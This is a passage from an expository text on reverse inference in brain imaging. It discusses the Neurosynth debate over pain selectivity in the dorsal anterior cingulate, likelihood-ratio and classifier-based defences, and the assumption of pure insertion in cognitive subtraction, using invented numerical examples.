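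Lieberman and Eisenberger mainly compared pain with three other groups of terms. Yarkoni likens this to asking people to choose among four colours and concluding that the winner is the only colour people like. Lieberman and Eisenberger left out several existing theories of the dACC, including theories about fear, learning the value of actions, and control of the heart and other organs. Yarkoni's reverse maps link several of the omitted terms to parts of the region, which is strong evidence against the claim that pain is the only process that can be inferred from activity there.

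A z-score depends on the number of studies as well as the strength of the link between a term and brain activity. Suppose a voxel is active in 18 percent of the papers that use a term and 6 percent of the others, in a database of 10,000 papers. The likelihood ratio, a measure of effect size, is 3 however many papers use the term, but the z-score is about 9.6 if 400 papers use it and 3.5 if only 50 do. Ranking terms by z-score therefore favours popular topics. When Yarkoni ranked terms by posterior probability instead, "experiencing" came first at one point in the dACC, at 86 percent, ahead of "pain" at 82 percent. At another point, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" came first.

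Lieberman and Eisenberger used z-scores because posteriors for rare terms are unreliable. Yarkoni agrees, but says the solution is to wait for more data. The objection undermines the ranking of all terms more than it does the table above. A link as strong as the one for pain would still have a z-score of about 9 with only 222 studies, the number for salience. The term "executive" has more studies than pain but no significant link at any of the eight points.

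Yarkoni compared pairs of terms directly, using only studies that matched one of the two terms but not both. Parts of the dACC were active more often in studies of pain than in studies of emotion or touch, but not reliably more often than in studies of salience, fear or autonomic control. Each comparison used only a few hundred studies, so it could have missed real differences.

Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to the first blog post, and Yarkoni responded in *Still not selective*. He argues that even a z-score of 12.4 doesn't establish whether the probability of pain given activity in the dACC is closer to 95 percent or 25 percent, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

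Wager and colleagues estimated this probability by hand. They found 647 studies in the database with activity within 8 mm of a point that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. They classified the first 240 by topic from their titles and abstracts, and only 12 percent were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that 19 percent were about attention, 12 percent each about emotion and memory, and 8 percent about language.

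This shows that someone who inferred pain from activity at that point would usually be wrong about a study picked at random, but not that the point is unselective. In Lieberman and Eisenberger's version of the database, 3.8 percent of studies used the term "pain". If about the same share were really about pain, activity at this point raised the probability that a study was about pain from 3.8 to 12 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. With Neurosynth's prior of 0.5, the same evidence would give a posterior of 0.78. The two sides' different probabilities may therefore describe much the same response in the brain. To compare the point's selectivity for pain and attention, we would also need to know what share of the whole database is about attention.

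In their original paper, Lieberman and Eisenberger defend the uniform prior by arguing that it stops common terms from overwhelming rare ones. That is a good reason to use it to measure selectivity. But a likelihood ratio of 3.5 is moderate evidence, well below what a region that responds only to pain would produce. Their own survival hypothesis also predicts responses to things other than pain, as both Wager and colleagues and Yarkoni point out.

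### Biases in the published record

Even the right statistic can mislead if the papers in the database don't accurately reflect how the brain works. One source of bias is that some experiences are easier to produce strongly in a scanner than others. Yarkoni points out that a heating device can reliably cause intense pain, while the pictures used to provoke emotions usually have a mild effect. The dACC could therefore show up more often in pain studies even if it did the same thing in pain and emotion, because the pain was stronger. Yarkoni suspects that this has happened, because large parts of the brain appear more active for pain than for almost any other term.

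Researchers' expectations can also bias the database. If they expect pain to activate the dACC, they may be more likely to look for activity there and report it. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge this problem, and Yarkoni considers it real but overstated. No one can measure the bias from the database, because it contains only the coordinates that researchers chose to publish.

The terms are an imperfect guide to what a study tested. "Salience" has several meanings, and some researchers call the dACC the anterior midcingulate cortex. Yarkoni and colleagues note that Neurosynth treats "pain", "nociception" and "noxious" as unrelated terms, and that it can't separate physical from emotional pain. This affects the cingulate dispute because a study of social rejection that often uses the word "pain" would count as evidence that the dACC responds to pain. Wager and colleagues reduced this problem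 by reading titles and abstracts, but a study's topic is not the same as the mental process that caused the activity.

### NeuroQuery and other successors

*NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* compared the term lists of several neuroscience databases and found that typically only about 30 percent of the terms in one also appeared in another. Closely related terms can also produce very different maps in Neurosynth. The paper introduced a tool to address these vocabulary problems.

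NeuroQuery is a model trained on the full text of 13,459 papers to learn which terms tend to occur together and which brain locations go with them. Given a word or a description of an experiment, it adds related terms and predicts where researchers would report activity. It can therefore map a rare term such as "aphasia" by using data on related terms such as "language". To test it on new combinations, the team removed every paper that mentioned both of two terms, trained the model on the rest, and predicted the map for the pair. Across 1,000 pairs, the median correlation between the predicted map and the map from the removed papers was 0.85.

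NeuroQuery performs forward inference, from a description to activity. Its maps don't test whether a region is reliably active, and they don't give the probability of a process given activity. Borrowing information from related terms helps with rare terms, but it also makes the maps of related processes more alike, which makes those processes harder to tell apart.

Many researchers still use Neurosynth's method for reverse inference, which is now part of a Python package called NiMARE. Boeken and Markett (2023), in *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile*, used it to study the intraparietal sulcus, a long groove towards the back of the brain. They kept the prior at 0.5 and took the 30 terms with the highest posteriors for each part of the sulcus. "Arithmetic", "calculation" and "numbers" appeared for every part in both hemispheres. The decoder lists terms whether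 or not their link to the region is statistically significant, so they had to remove the unreliable ones afterwards. They also removed terms that don't describe mental processes, since the database includes phrases such as "greater extent".

According to *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* (2026), people can also use Neurosynth's online decoder on maps of things other than brain activity, including where genes are active. A gene map may have a similar layout to the map for pain, but this is not evidence that anyone was in pain or that the gene contributes to pain.

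*Neurosynth Compose* (2026) presents a web platform where researchers can build their own meta-analyses. According to the paper, a manual review can take hundreds of hours, and the annotations often stay in private files. Researchers who select studies themselves can check what each one tested instead of relying on word counts, but they are still limited to the tasks that others chose to run and the activity that others chose to report.

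## Defences and reformulations of reverse inference

Databases such as Neurosynth show how a brain region responds across the tasks researchers have studied. Many regions are active in a wide range of them, and some neuroscientists have concluded that nobody should make reverse inferences at all. In 2013 Poldrack noted with regret that peer reviewers had started to write about the "reverse inference fallacy", a phrase he said he would never use in a review.

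Defenders of reverse inference accept that it is not deductively valid, and mostly accept that few regions respond to only one process. They argue that a region's responses across all tasks are the wrong basis for judging what its activity means in a particular study, but they disagree about what to use instead.

### Selectivity within one task

The psychologist Florian Hutzler (2014) proposed calculating selectivity within the task that people are doing in the scanner. In outline, the argument runs:

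1. A researcher who sees activity in a region knows which task the person was doing.
2. How often the region is active in other tasks is therefore irrelevant.
3. Both activation rates should come from earlier data on the same task, T. The likelihood ratio is then P(A | X, T) / P(A | not X, T).
4. In some tasks this ratio is high, even though the region is active in many other tasks. Its activity is then strong evidence for process X.

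Restricting the comparison to one kind of task can change the likelihood ratio a lot, as some invented figures show. Calzavarini and Cevolani use the precuneus, near the back of the brain, as an example of a region that responds to mental imagery. Suppose it is active in 60 percent of the studies in which people picture things and in 45 percent of all other studies. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, so activity there is very weak evidence of imagery. Now suppose that among reading tasks alone, it is active in 60 percent of those that lead people to picture what they read and in only 10 percent of those that don't. The ratio is then 6, and activity there raises the probability of imagery from a prior of 0.5 to 0.86.

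To use this method, researchers need earlier data from the same task, including cases with and without the process. To avoid a circular argument, they also need a way to tell these cases apart that does not depend on the region, such as asking people what they pictured. Finally, they need enough cases. If the 60 and 10 percent came from 20 studies each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 6 would run from about 1.5 to 23.

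The second step of the argument is not fully justified, because knowing the task rules out other tasks but not the processes they engage. Someone listening to a ringing phone isn't taking part in a study of disgust or pain, but the ringing may still annoy them, and annoyance may activate the insula. Hutzler's ratio allows for this only if the earlier data include people who found the ringing annoying.

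Poldrack points out that he and Anthony Wagner made a similar argument in 2004. When they interpreted scans of people repeating words, they were deciding whether a region's activity reflected the words' sound or their meaning. It therefore mattered whether the region responded to meaning, as some earlier scans suggested, but not whether it was also active when people moved their hands. Restricting the inference to one kind of task ruled out some alternatives, but not the most important one.

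Poldrack's objection remains that researchers rarely have earlier data from a similar task. Lindstrom, for instance, would have needed scans of people known to love their phones and people known not to, all listening to a ringtone. This is a fair criticism of how researchers have used reverse inference, but not of Hutzler's method, because researchers can collect the missing data by scanning people with and without the process before they interpret the case they care about.

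### Comparing two named hypotheses

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) defends reverse inference by narrowing its conclusion. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain, Machery restates it in purely "likelihoodist" terms, which avoids the need to choose a prior. Likelihoodists hold that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the evidence more probable than the second does. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. To compare process X with a rival process Y, a researcher needs only this ratio:

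P(A | X) / P(A | Y)

Machery distinguishes diagnosticity, which compares one process with a particular alternative, from selectivity, which compares it with all others. A brain region can respond to dozens of processes and still be diagnostic between two of them.

The method requires each hypothesis to imply a definite chance that the region will be active. Heit describes a debate about deductive reasoning that does not meet this requirement. According to mental logic theory, people apply logical rules to sentences. According to mental model theory, they imagine the situation described and look for counterexamples. Many researchers expected activity on the left side of the brain if mental logic theory was right, and on the right side if mental model theory was. But supporters of mental logic may never have predicted activity in any particular region, and some supporters of mental models suggested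 that left-sided activity could fit their theory too, because people need language areas to understand an argument. If both theories are compatible with activity on either side, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whichever side is active.

Even with definite predictions, the likelihood and Bayesian readings can lead to different conclusions about the same scan. Suppose that people who hear their phone ring feel either love for it or nothing in particular. To use invented numbers, the insula is active in 60 percent of those who feel love and 20 percent of those who feel nothing, and the prior probability of love is 0.1. A volunteer's insula is active. On the likelihood reading, the scan favours love by 3 to 1, so a researcher could report it as evidence for love over indifference. On the Bayesian reading, the odds of love rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25, so the researcher should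 still judge indifference more probable.

As with Broca's area, the scan can make a process more likely and still leave it improbable. Reporting only the ratio lets readers apply their own priors, which is useful when they disagree about how plausible love was before the scan.

Both hypotheses may also be wrong. Suppose that a ringing phone often just startles people, and that being startled activates the insula 90 percent of the time. Heit gives a version of Bayes' theorem for any number of rival theories. It multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the result under that theory, then divides by the sum of these products for all the theories. With three hypotheses, the example becomes:

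| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of insula activity | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| No particular feeling | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Startled | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

The scan still favours love over indifference by 3 to 1, but it leaves the probability of love almost unchanged at 0.05. A Bayesian who overlooked the third hypothesis would also be misled, and would put the probability of love at 0.25. Philosophers call this choosing the best of a bad lot. It can happen in real research. Heit points out that the studies comparing mental logic with mental models did not consider a third family of theories, in which people treat deduction as a judgment of probability.

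Machery's defence justifies concluding that activity favours one hypothesis over another, but researchers often want to conclude more. For example, De Quervain and colleagues concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing cheats. A likelihood ratio comparing satisfaction with one other motive would not establish this, because it would not rule out a third motive.

### Networks and causal relations

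Another approach keeps the broad question of which process a person is using, but looks for something more selective than a single brain region. Calzavarini and Cevolani attribute this approach to Klein (2012) and to Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson (2016), who would base reverse inferences on networks of regions.

Statistically, a combination of regions can be selective for a function even if none of the individual regions is. Suppose one region is active during reading and arithmetic, and another during reading and music. Neither region's activity is enough to identify reading, but if both are active and the person is doing only one of the three activities, the person is reading.

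The causal argument goes further, because the same regions may influence each other differently in different tasks. In their slides *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms of Mind using fMRI*, Ramsey, Sanchez Romero and Glymour aim to infer which regions affect which others during a task, and they call these relations the "causome". They hope to find some relations that are specific to a kind of task by comparing them with those in people at rest. For example, two regions might be equally active when people read aloud and when they repeat spoken words, so activity alone would not distinguish the two tasks. The direction of influence would distinguish them if the first region drove the second during reading and the second drove the first during repetition.

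A reverse inference that relies on the direction of influence between brain regions is only as good as the evidence for that direction. Because fMRI tracks blood flow, a region whose blood vessels respond slowly may appear to be driven by a region that it drives. A third region may also drive both. Researchers can correct for some of these problems, but the inference then depends on a causal model as well as a measured response.

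The causal pattern must also be selective. A network that works in the same way during many tasks supports reverse inference no better than a region that is active in many tasks. Michael Anderson, a critic of matching single regions to single functions, argued in 2014 that networks may have several functions too. Machery replied that this worry was still speculative and that networks, or patterns of activity within them, might be far more selective than individual regions. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how often the pattern occurs with and without the process, as Poldrack did for Broca's area.

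### Suggesting a hypothesis or supporting one

The strength a reverse inference needs depends on how researchers use its conclusion. Calzavarini and Cevolani treat reverse inference as a form of abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. For example, if fish fossils turn up far inland, the sea may once have covered the land. In a *strong* abduction, we accept the best available explanation, at least for now, while in a *weak* one, we conclude only that it deserves to be tested.

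Their main example of a strong reverse inference is Lieberman and Eisenberger's claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain. They see Yarkoni's complaint that this claim rests on comparing pain with only a few other groups of terms as a case of the bad lot objection. But they reject Yarkoni's conclusion that activity there in a particular study tells us "almost nothing" about whether the person is in pain. They consider it premature because neuroscientists have not yet agreed on how to decide which explanation is best. Some researchers compare posterior probabilities and others compare Bayes factors, which can favour different hypotheses.

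That conflict can't arise from Neurosynth's standard maps, however, because they use a uniform prior, and both measures then rank the terms the same way. The measures can disagree only when the terms have different priors, as they would in most real studies. The lack of an agreed criterion is as much a reason for caution about strong reverse inferences as about Yarkoni's pessimism.

Their case for weak reverse inference is more convincing. One of their examples is a study by Xenophontos and colleagues (2020) of how an unusual number of sex chromosomes affects the brain. The team used scans of 301 people to map where extra chromosomes were associated with a thicker or thinner cortex, the brain's outer layer. They compared this map with Neurosynth's maps for 50 topics and noted every correlation of at least 0.1, positive or negative. The thicker areas resembled the maps for emotion, pain and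 inhibition, and the thinner areas resembled those for vision, movement, arithmetic and attention.

A correlation of 0.1 means that the maps share only 1 percent of their variation, so it would be a poor reason to believe that a change in cortical thickness had impaired anyone's attention. But Xenophontos and colleagues used the result to suggest what to study next, and called for further brain imaging to test whether the changes in structure match changes in function.

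Weak inferences can also reveal associations that researchers have overlooked. Pauli and colleagues (2016) used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones. For each zone, they compared how often studies with and without a given term reported activity there. The zone at the front and bottom of the striatum was linked to reward, as expected. More surprisingly, the back of the caudate nucleus was linked to working memory and arithmetic. Most researchers had associated these abilities with the cortex, where, according to the team, studies of them tend to report most of the activity.

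Genon and colleagues (2017) found that part of the left premotor cortex was associated with long-term memory, imagining scenes and deception. They suggested that it performs a more basic operation that all three require, and later proposed that this operation is sequence processing. This goes beyond choosing an existing label, because the operation need not have been the subject of any study in the database. But researchers can easily invent an operation broad enough to cover any list of tasks. To test the proposal, they would need two tasks that differ only in how much sequence processing they require, and a prediction about the region's activity in each.

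A weak reverse inference can be useful even if it is usually wrong, if it leads researchers to good hypotheses more often than their other ways of choosing them. Poldrack's figures for Broca's area are good enough for this, since activity that raises the probability of language processing from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a language experiment twice as likely to find it. The hypothesis still needs a new test, because others may cite it as a finding, or researchers may count the scan that led them to it again as evidence for it.

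### From locations to patterns

In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish inferences based on the location of activity from inferences based on its pattern. Their example of the first kind concerns mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Some researchers have taken activity in areas thought to contain these neurons as evidence that we understand other people by simulating them, an inference that depends on knowing what those areas do. Pattern-based inference avoids the need for this knowledge by using a classifier, a program that learns from examples to label patterns of activity.

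Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, explains how a common type, the linear support vector machine, works. Researchers scan people during tasks whose labels they know, such as looking at words or looking at faces. Each scan becomes a list of numbers, one for each voxel, often tens of thousands of them. The program assigns every voxel a weight, w, and calculates a score from the voxels' signals, x:

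score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. The number b shifts the boundary between them. Many sets of weights may separate the training examples, and the program selects the set with the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. Researchers then fix the weights and test the classifier on scans that were not used to train it, often from a different person.

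A classifier can distinguish two conditions even when their average signals are the same, as an example with two voxels shows. Suppose words produce signals of 3 and 1 in the two voxels, and faces produce signals of 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who averages over the region finds no difference. A classifier with weights of 1 and −1 gives words a score of 2 and faces a score of −2. If a new scan has signals of 2.5 and 1.5, its score is 1, which is positive, so the classifier labels it "words".

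In 2009 Poldrack himself tried to improve reverse inference. With Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson, he tested whether a classifier could identify the task a person was doing from their brain scans. They combined scans from 130 people, each of whom had done one of eight tasks, and repeatedly trained classifiers on some people's scans and tested them on others'. The best classifiers identified the right task about 80 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

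Del Pinal and Nathan's argument for classifiers rests on what they call the linking condition. To infer from a pattern of activity that a disputed task engages process X rather than process Y, we need independent evidence that the pattern is associated with X. When researchers study single regions, they must get that evidence from other studies, where the region may have been active for many reasons. With a classifier, they can collect the evidence in the same experiment. They train the classifier on tasks known to engage X or Y, measure how reliably it distinguishes them, and then apply it to the disputed task.

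Kamitani and Tong (2005) used this design to study visual attention. They trained a classifier on activity in the visual cortex while people looked at stripes tilted to the left or the right. Then they showed both sets of stripes on top of each other and asked people to pay attention to one set. The image was the same in both cases, but the classifier identified the attended set nearly 80 percent of the time.

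Pattern-based inference therefore supplies the data that Hutzler's method needs and compares named hypotheses, as Machery recommends. It also shares a weakness with Machery's method, because a classifier trained only on X and Y labels every new scan X or Y, even if the person is doing something else.

### How strong is evidence from a classifier?

Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy, which is easy to convert into a likelihood ratio. Weiskopf describes a study by Wager and colleagues (2013) in which a classifier correctly labelled 93 percent of cases of painful heat and 93 percent of cases of harmless warmth. The label "pain" was therefore about 13 times as likely with painful heat as with warmth. That is strong evidence on Jeffreys' scale, and much stronger than activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate provides. But the ratio applies only to the comparison with warmth, and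 it could be lower against fear, nausea or watching someone else get hurt.

Some decoding results are much weaker than they sound. Soon and colleagues (2013) let people choose freely whether to add or subtract two numbers. They reported that activity in two brain regions predicted the choice with 59 percent accuracy four seconds before people became aware of making it. If accuracy was the same for addition and subtraction, the likelihood ratio is 0.59 divided by 0.41, or about 1.4. A result like this may be statistically reliable over many trials, but the activity on any one trial is weak evidence of what the person will choose.

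Applying a classifier to a new kind of task can weaken the evidence further. Knops and colleagues (2009) used activity in part of the parietal lobe to train a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements, which it did with about 70 percent accuracy. They then applied it, unchanged, to scans of people adding and subtracting. It labelled 61 percent of the additions "right" and 49 percent of the subtractions "left". They concluded that the region contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic.

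The label "right" is therefore only 1.2 times as likely during addition as during subtraction. If a scan from an unknown task gets that label, the person may be looking to the right, adding numbers or doing something that both require. Weiskopf points out that this is the same problem that arises when one region has several functions, which classifiers were supposed to avoid.

### Predicting a task without revealing the process

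Weiskopf's main objection is to the principle that if a classifier can distinguish the brain activity produced by two tasks, the tasks involve different cognitive processes. He finds this principle behind many decoding studies and implicit in Del Pinal and Nathan's argument. The reason given for it is that any difference in processing must appear somewhere in the brain. But this only shows that different processes produce different activity. Inferring different processes from different activity affirms the consequent, the same fallacy Poldrack found in the three-step argument.

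The missing premise is that only a relevant difference in processing would let the classifier succeed, and this is often false. If people press one button in the first task and another in the second, a classifier can identify the task from activity in the motor cortex. Weiskopf notes that in the study by Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson, classifiers that each used only one small patch of cortex were right 30 to 50 percent of the time for dozens of patches, which is far better than guessing among eight tasks. Those patches probably don't all carry out the process that makes their task distinctive, since tasks also differ in what people see and how they respond.

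For this reason Weiskopf separates two aims. In *predictive* reverse inference, activity is a marker, like a blood test that detects a disease without measuring its cause. In *functional* reverse inference, activity indicates a process because the region's function is to carry it out. Suppose one region performs a process and reliably triggers activity in a second region. Activity in the second region predicts the process just as well, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the second region performs it. A classifier can therefore be excellent at detecting a state from activity but a poor guide to what each region does.

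The weights can be misleading too. Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed that the voxels with the largest weights are not always the source of the signal. In a simplified version of their example, the signal in one region is s + 2n, where s depends on the task and n is noise. The signal in a second region is just n. The classifier can recover s by subtracting twice the second signal from the first. This gives the second region twice as much weight as the first, although the second region contains no information about the task. Critics have replied that such cases arise only when the noise is strong compared with the signal. Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know how strong the noise is.

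The weights also depend on how researchers set up the classifier. Rasmussen and colleagues (2012) varied a setting that controls how strictly a classifier must keep its weights simple. The most accurate version was right 72 percent of the time, but training it on different data produced weights that bore no resemblance to each other. When they made the weights more reproducible, with a correlation of 0.5, accuracy fell to 50 percent. Baldassarre and colleagues (2017) compared six methods and found that the best classifiers agreed on the five most important regions, but the total number of regions they used ranged from 10 to 106.

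Such instability matters little if the only aim is to identify a task, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to learn which regions perform it. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, urges caution about using decoding to solve the problem of reverse inference, and his longer paper explains that a classifier has no built-in causal direction. The same mathematics can sort handwritten postcodes, where nobody supposes that the ink causes the label. When researchers use a brain scan to decode which picture someone saw, they infer a cause from its effect.

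Del Pinal and Nathan could accept much of this. According to Weiskopf, they hold that reverse inference should only address which processes a disputed task is likely to engage, not how the brain carries them out. That restriction is reasonable, but a classifier could still succeed by detecting button presses or other differences between tasks. Even to infer that a task engages X, we need to know that the classifier succeeded because of X. Researchers can check this by making the tasks alike in every other respect, or by testing whether the classifier still works when people respond differently.

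### Decodable information that the brain may not use

Information can be present in a region without contributing to anything the person does. Weiskopf cites Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), among others, for this point. They argue that successful decoding shows that information is available to an experimenter with a powerful classifier and a full set of labels, but not that other parts of the brain read or act on it.

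The primary visual cortex, for example, responds mainly to simple features such as edges, but its activity can help a classifier identify complex objects, because different objects have different edges. Decoding "chair" from this area would not show that the area recognises chairs, since its activity can contain information about objects that the area itself may not use.

One way to test whether the brain uses decoded information is to compare that information with behaviour. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) decoded whether people were looking at something animate from regions all along the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects. But only some of those regions had activity that was related to how quickly people categorised what they saw. These regions are better candidates for a role in the decision, but the result does not prove that they have one, since their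 activity might reflect processing that happens elsewhere.

A classifier can also fail to detect information that is present, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. Dubois and colleagues (2015) could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI patterns in a macaque brain area, although recordings from single neurons in the same area contained information about it. A likely explanation is that neurons with similar responses are scattered, so each voxel averages over neurons that respond to different faces.

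Weiskopf thinks researchers should keep using decoding, but at the start of an investigation, to identify regions worth studying further and facts that any account of those regions must explain. He would trust a result more if different classifiers and settings picked out the same regions and if activity there was related to behaviour. Calzavarini and Cevolani recommend a similar approach, which they call weak reverse inference.

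### Where Poldrack and the defenders agree

Poldrack had already allowed in his 2006 article that reverse inference could help researchers discover new facts, and he compared it to Peirce's abduction. He repeated this in his reply to Hutzler, and added that he had always aimed to measure the limits of reverse inference and to improve it, including with machine learning. None of the defences justifies the
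practice he criticised of explaining unexpected activity after the fact. Hutzler's method would require data from the same task, Machery's would require a stated rival hypothesis, and Del Pinal and Nathan's would require a classifier tested on known cases.

They also agree that activity can be evidence for a process only if it is more likely with that process than with the alternatives. They disagree mainly about which alternatives to include and whether to add a prior. These choices depend on the question, so a region can help decide between two explanations of one task but be almost useless for interpreting a scan without context.

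All of the methods also need some cases in which researchers already know what process people are using. This knowledge usually comes from forward inference, which most neuroscientists consider safer than reverse inference. The philosopher Adina Roskies disagrees. According to the abstract of a talk, UC Irvine's *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), she holds that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and that forward inference is more problematic than they have recognised.

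*Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) points out that standard brain mapping supports conclusions about how regions respond to tasks, not about what the regions do. To isolate a mental process, researchers usually subtract the activity in a control task and assume that only the process of interest remains. If that assumption is wrong, P(A | X) describes the wrong process, and a better prior or classifier will not correct the error.

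## Subtracting one task from another

Someone who reads aloud in a scanner also looks, pays attention, moves their mouth and hears their own voice, and each of these changes the signal somewhere in the brain. A control task should therefore involve everything except the process researchers want to isolate. Subtracting one task from another is called cognitive subtraction, and the method is more than a century older than brain imaging.

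### From reaction times to brain scans

In 1850 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that nerve signals travel at only about 30 metres per second. The University of Iowa's *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) credits this work with introducing subtraction and with suggesting that thoughts might take a measurable time too. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the idea to mental processes. Hanover College's *PSY/CS330 Human Factors* (2001) lists the three tasks:

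- In the a-reaction, there is one signal and one response.
- In the b-reaction, there are several signals, each with its own response.
- In the c-reaction, there are several signals, but people respond to only one of them.

The c-reaction requires people to identify the signal, and the b-reaction also requires them to select a response. For example, if the a-, c- and b-reactions took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, identification would take 40 milliseconds and selection 50.

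Petersen, Fox, Posner and colleagues (1988) applied the same logic to brain scans in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*. They built up a language task in steps and subtracted the scan for each step from the scan for the next. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years* (Price, 2012) lists the functions they assigned to each brain area.

| Subtraction | Intended process | Main areas |
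|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing nouns, minus looking at a fixation point | Perceiving words | Left extrastriate cortex (seen words), left temporoparietal cortex (heard words) |
| Repeating the nouns aloud, minus seeing or hearing them | Planning and producing speech | Left premotor cortex, left anterior insula, supplementary motor area, rolandic cortex |
| Saying a related verb, such as "eat" for "cake", minus repeating the noun | Finding a meaning and choosing a response | Left ventral and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate |

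The team assigned semantic association, word generation and response selection to the areas in the last row. These processes all enter at the same step, so one subtraction can't separate them, and the team needed other evidence to do so.

The control task in that row also has a flaw. In a follow-up study, the same group showed people real words and pseudowords, which follow English spelling rules but mean nothing. The left frontal area that the group had linked to meaning was more active for the real words, even though people only looked at them. People therefore seem to process meaning without being told to, and probably do so while repeating nouns. If so, the third subtraction removed some of the activity it was supposed to reveal.

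### Pure insertion

Subtraction works only if researchers can add a component to a task without changing how the brain carries out the existing ones. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, call this assumption pure insertion. Their later review, *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), adds that the new component must not trigger any further processes.

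Even Donders's tasks do not fit this assumption well. In the c-reaction, people must decide whether to respond, which the a-reaction does not require. Subtracting the a-reaction time from the c-reaction time therefore gives the time for identification plus that decision.

In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argue that pure insertion does not hold for how the brain carries out cognitive processes. Suppose, for example, that a region's signal is 10 at baseline, 14 when a task engages process A, 13 when it engages process B, and 21 when it engages both.

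| | Without B | With B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| With A | 14 | 21 | 7 |

Process A alone adds 4 to a baseline signal of 10, and process B alone adds 3, so pure insertion predicts a signal of 17 for both together. The actual signal is 21. The extra 4 is an interaction, which means the effect of one process depends on whether the other is present. A researcher who compares only "both" with "A alone" finds a difference of 7 and attributes all of it to B, although B adds just 3 when A is absent.

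In general, let m be the baseline signal, a and b the effects of each process alone, and i the interaction. Then:

both − A alone = (m + a + b + i) − (m + a) = b + i

Pure insertion is the assumption that i is zero. If i is negative, the subtraction can hide a real effect. If the signal for both processes together had been 14, the difference would have been zero, even though B alone raises the signal by 3.

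An interaction may reflect real processing in the brain. Friston and Price suggest treating it as a separate component, the integration of the old process with the new one. The researcher in the example measured the 7 correctly but mislabelled it "B".

The team tested for such an effect by scanning six people 12 times each with positron emission tomography. The volunteers looked at coloured objects or meaningless coloured shapes. In some scans they said "yes" to each picture, and in others they named the object or the colour of the shape. A region in the left inferior temporal lobe responded more to objects than to shapes when people were naming, but not when they were saying "yes". The researchers would have missed this region if they had used only the "yes" conditions, and it would have looked like an area for recognising objects if they had used only the naming conditions.

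This demonstrates the problem well but is fairly weak evidence about that region. Friston and Price's published map uses a threshold of p < 0.05, uncorrected for the number of voxels tested, so about one in 20 voxels with no effect would pass by chance. The two naming tasks also differ in that there are far more object names than common colour names to choose from.

Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, applies the argument to reading. Suppose an area near the back of the brain is more active when people see words than when they see strings of made-up letters. Researchers might call it a "word-form area", but it might respond to any string of letters, and more strongly when other areas retrieve the sound of a word. The follow-up by Petersen's group found that the area they had linked to visual word forms responded to words and pseudowords but not to unfamiliar letter strings. This does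 not rule out Friston's alternative, because people can sound out both words and pseudowords.

### Testing for interactions

Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with reaction times. According to Sanders's *Reaction Processes*, researchers realised in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis. Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) proposed an alternative, the additive-factor method. The experimenter keeps the task the same and varies factors that should slow particular stages of it. If two factors affect different stages, the delays they cause should add up. If the delays interact, the factors probably affect the same stage.

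*Timing the Brain* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. Dehaene divided the task into four stages and chose a factor for each:

- For identifying the number, it appeared as a digit or a word.
- For comparing it with five, it was close to five or far from it.
- For choosing a response, people used their dominant or their other hand.
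- For checking the answer, Dehaene compared errors with correct responses.

The effects were additive. If a written word adds 30 milliseconds to the response time and a close comparison adds 50, the two together add 80. This supports the division into stages, provided that the stages run one after another. Sternberg's method avoids adding a whole new process to the task, but the researcher still has to propose the stages and decide which factor should affect each.

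Factorial designs apply the same test in brain imaging. Researchers run every combination of two or more factors, as in the experiment with objects and naming, and measure the interaction directly. In the invented example, the interaction is the effect of B with A minus the effect of B without A, or 7 − 3 = 4. The design also gives the main effect of B, which is the average of those two effects, or 5. This average can mislead when the interaction is large, since B adds 7 with A and 3 without it.

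A factorial design lets researchers measure the interaction instead of assuming it is zero, but interpreting it requires assumptions about how the signal relates to neural activity. Suppose that neural activity is 1 at baseline, 2 with either process and 3 with both, so the effects add exactly. If the blood-flow signal were the square of neural activity, the scanner would record 1, 4, 4 and 9, which gives a spurious interaction of 2 (9 − 4 − 4 + 1). Henson raises a similar concern about comparing regions, because blood flow may respond to neural activity differently in each.

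An interaction in which an effect changes direction is safer, because stretching or compressing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall as long as more neural activity always means a stronger signal. Friston describes an experiment in which people heard letters and either repeated them or thought of words beginning with them. In part of the posterior temporal cortex, activity rose as people repeated letters faster but fell as they came up with words faster.

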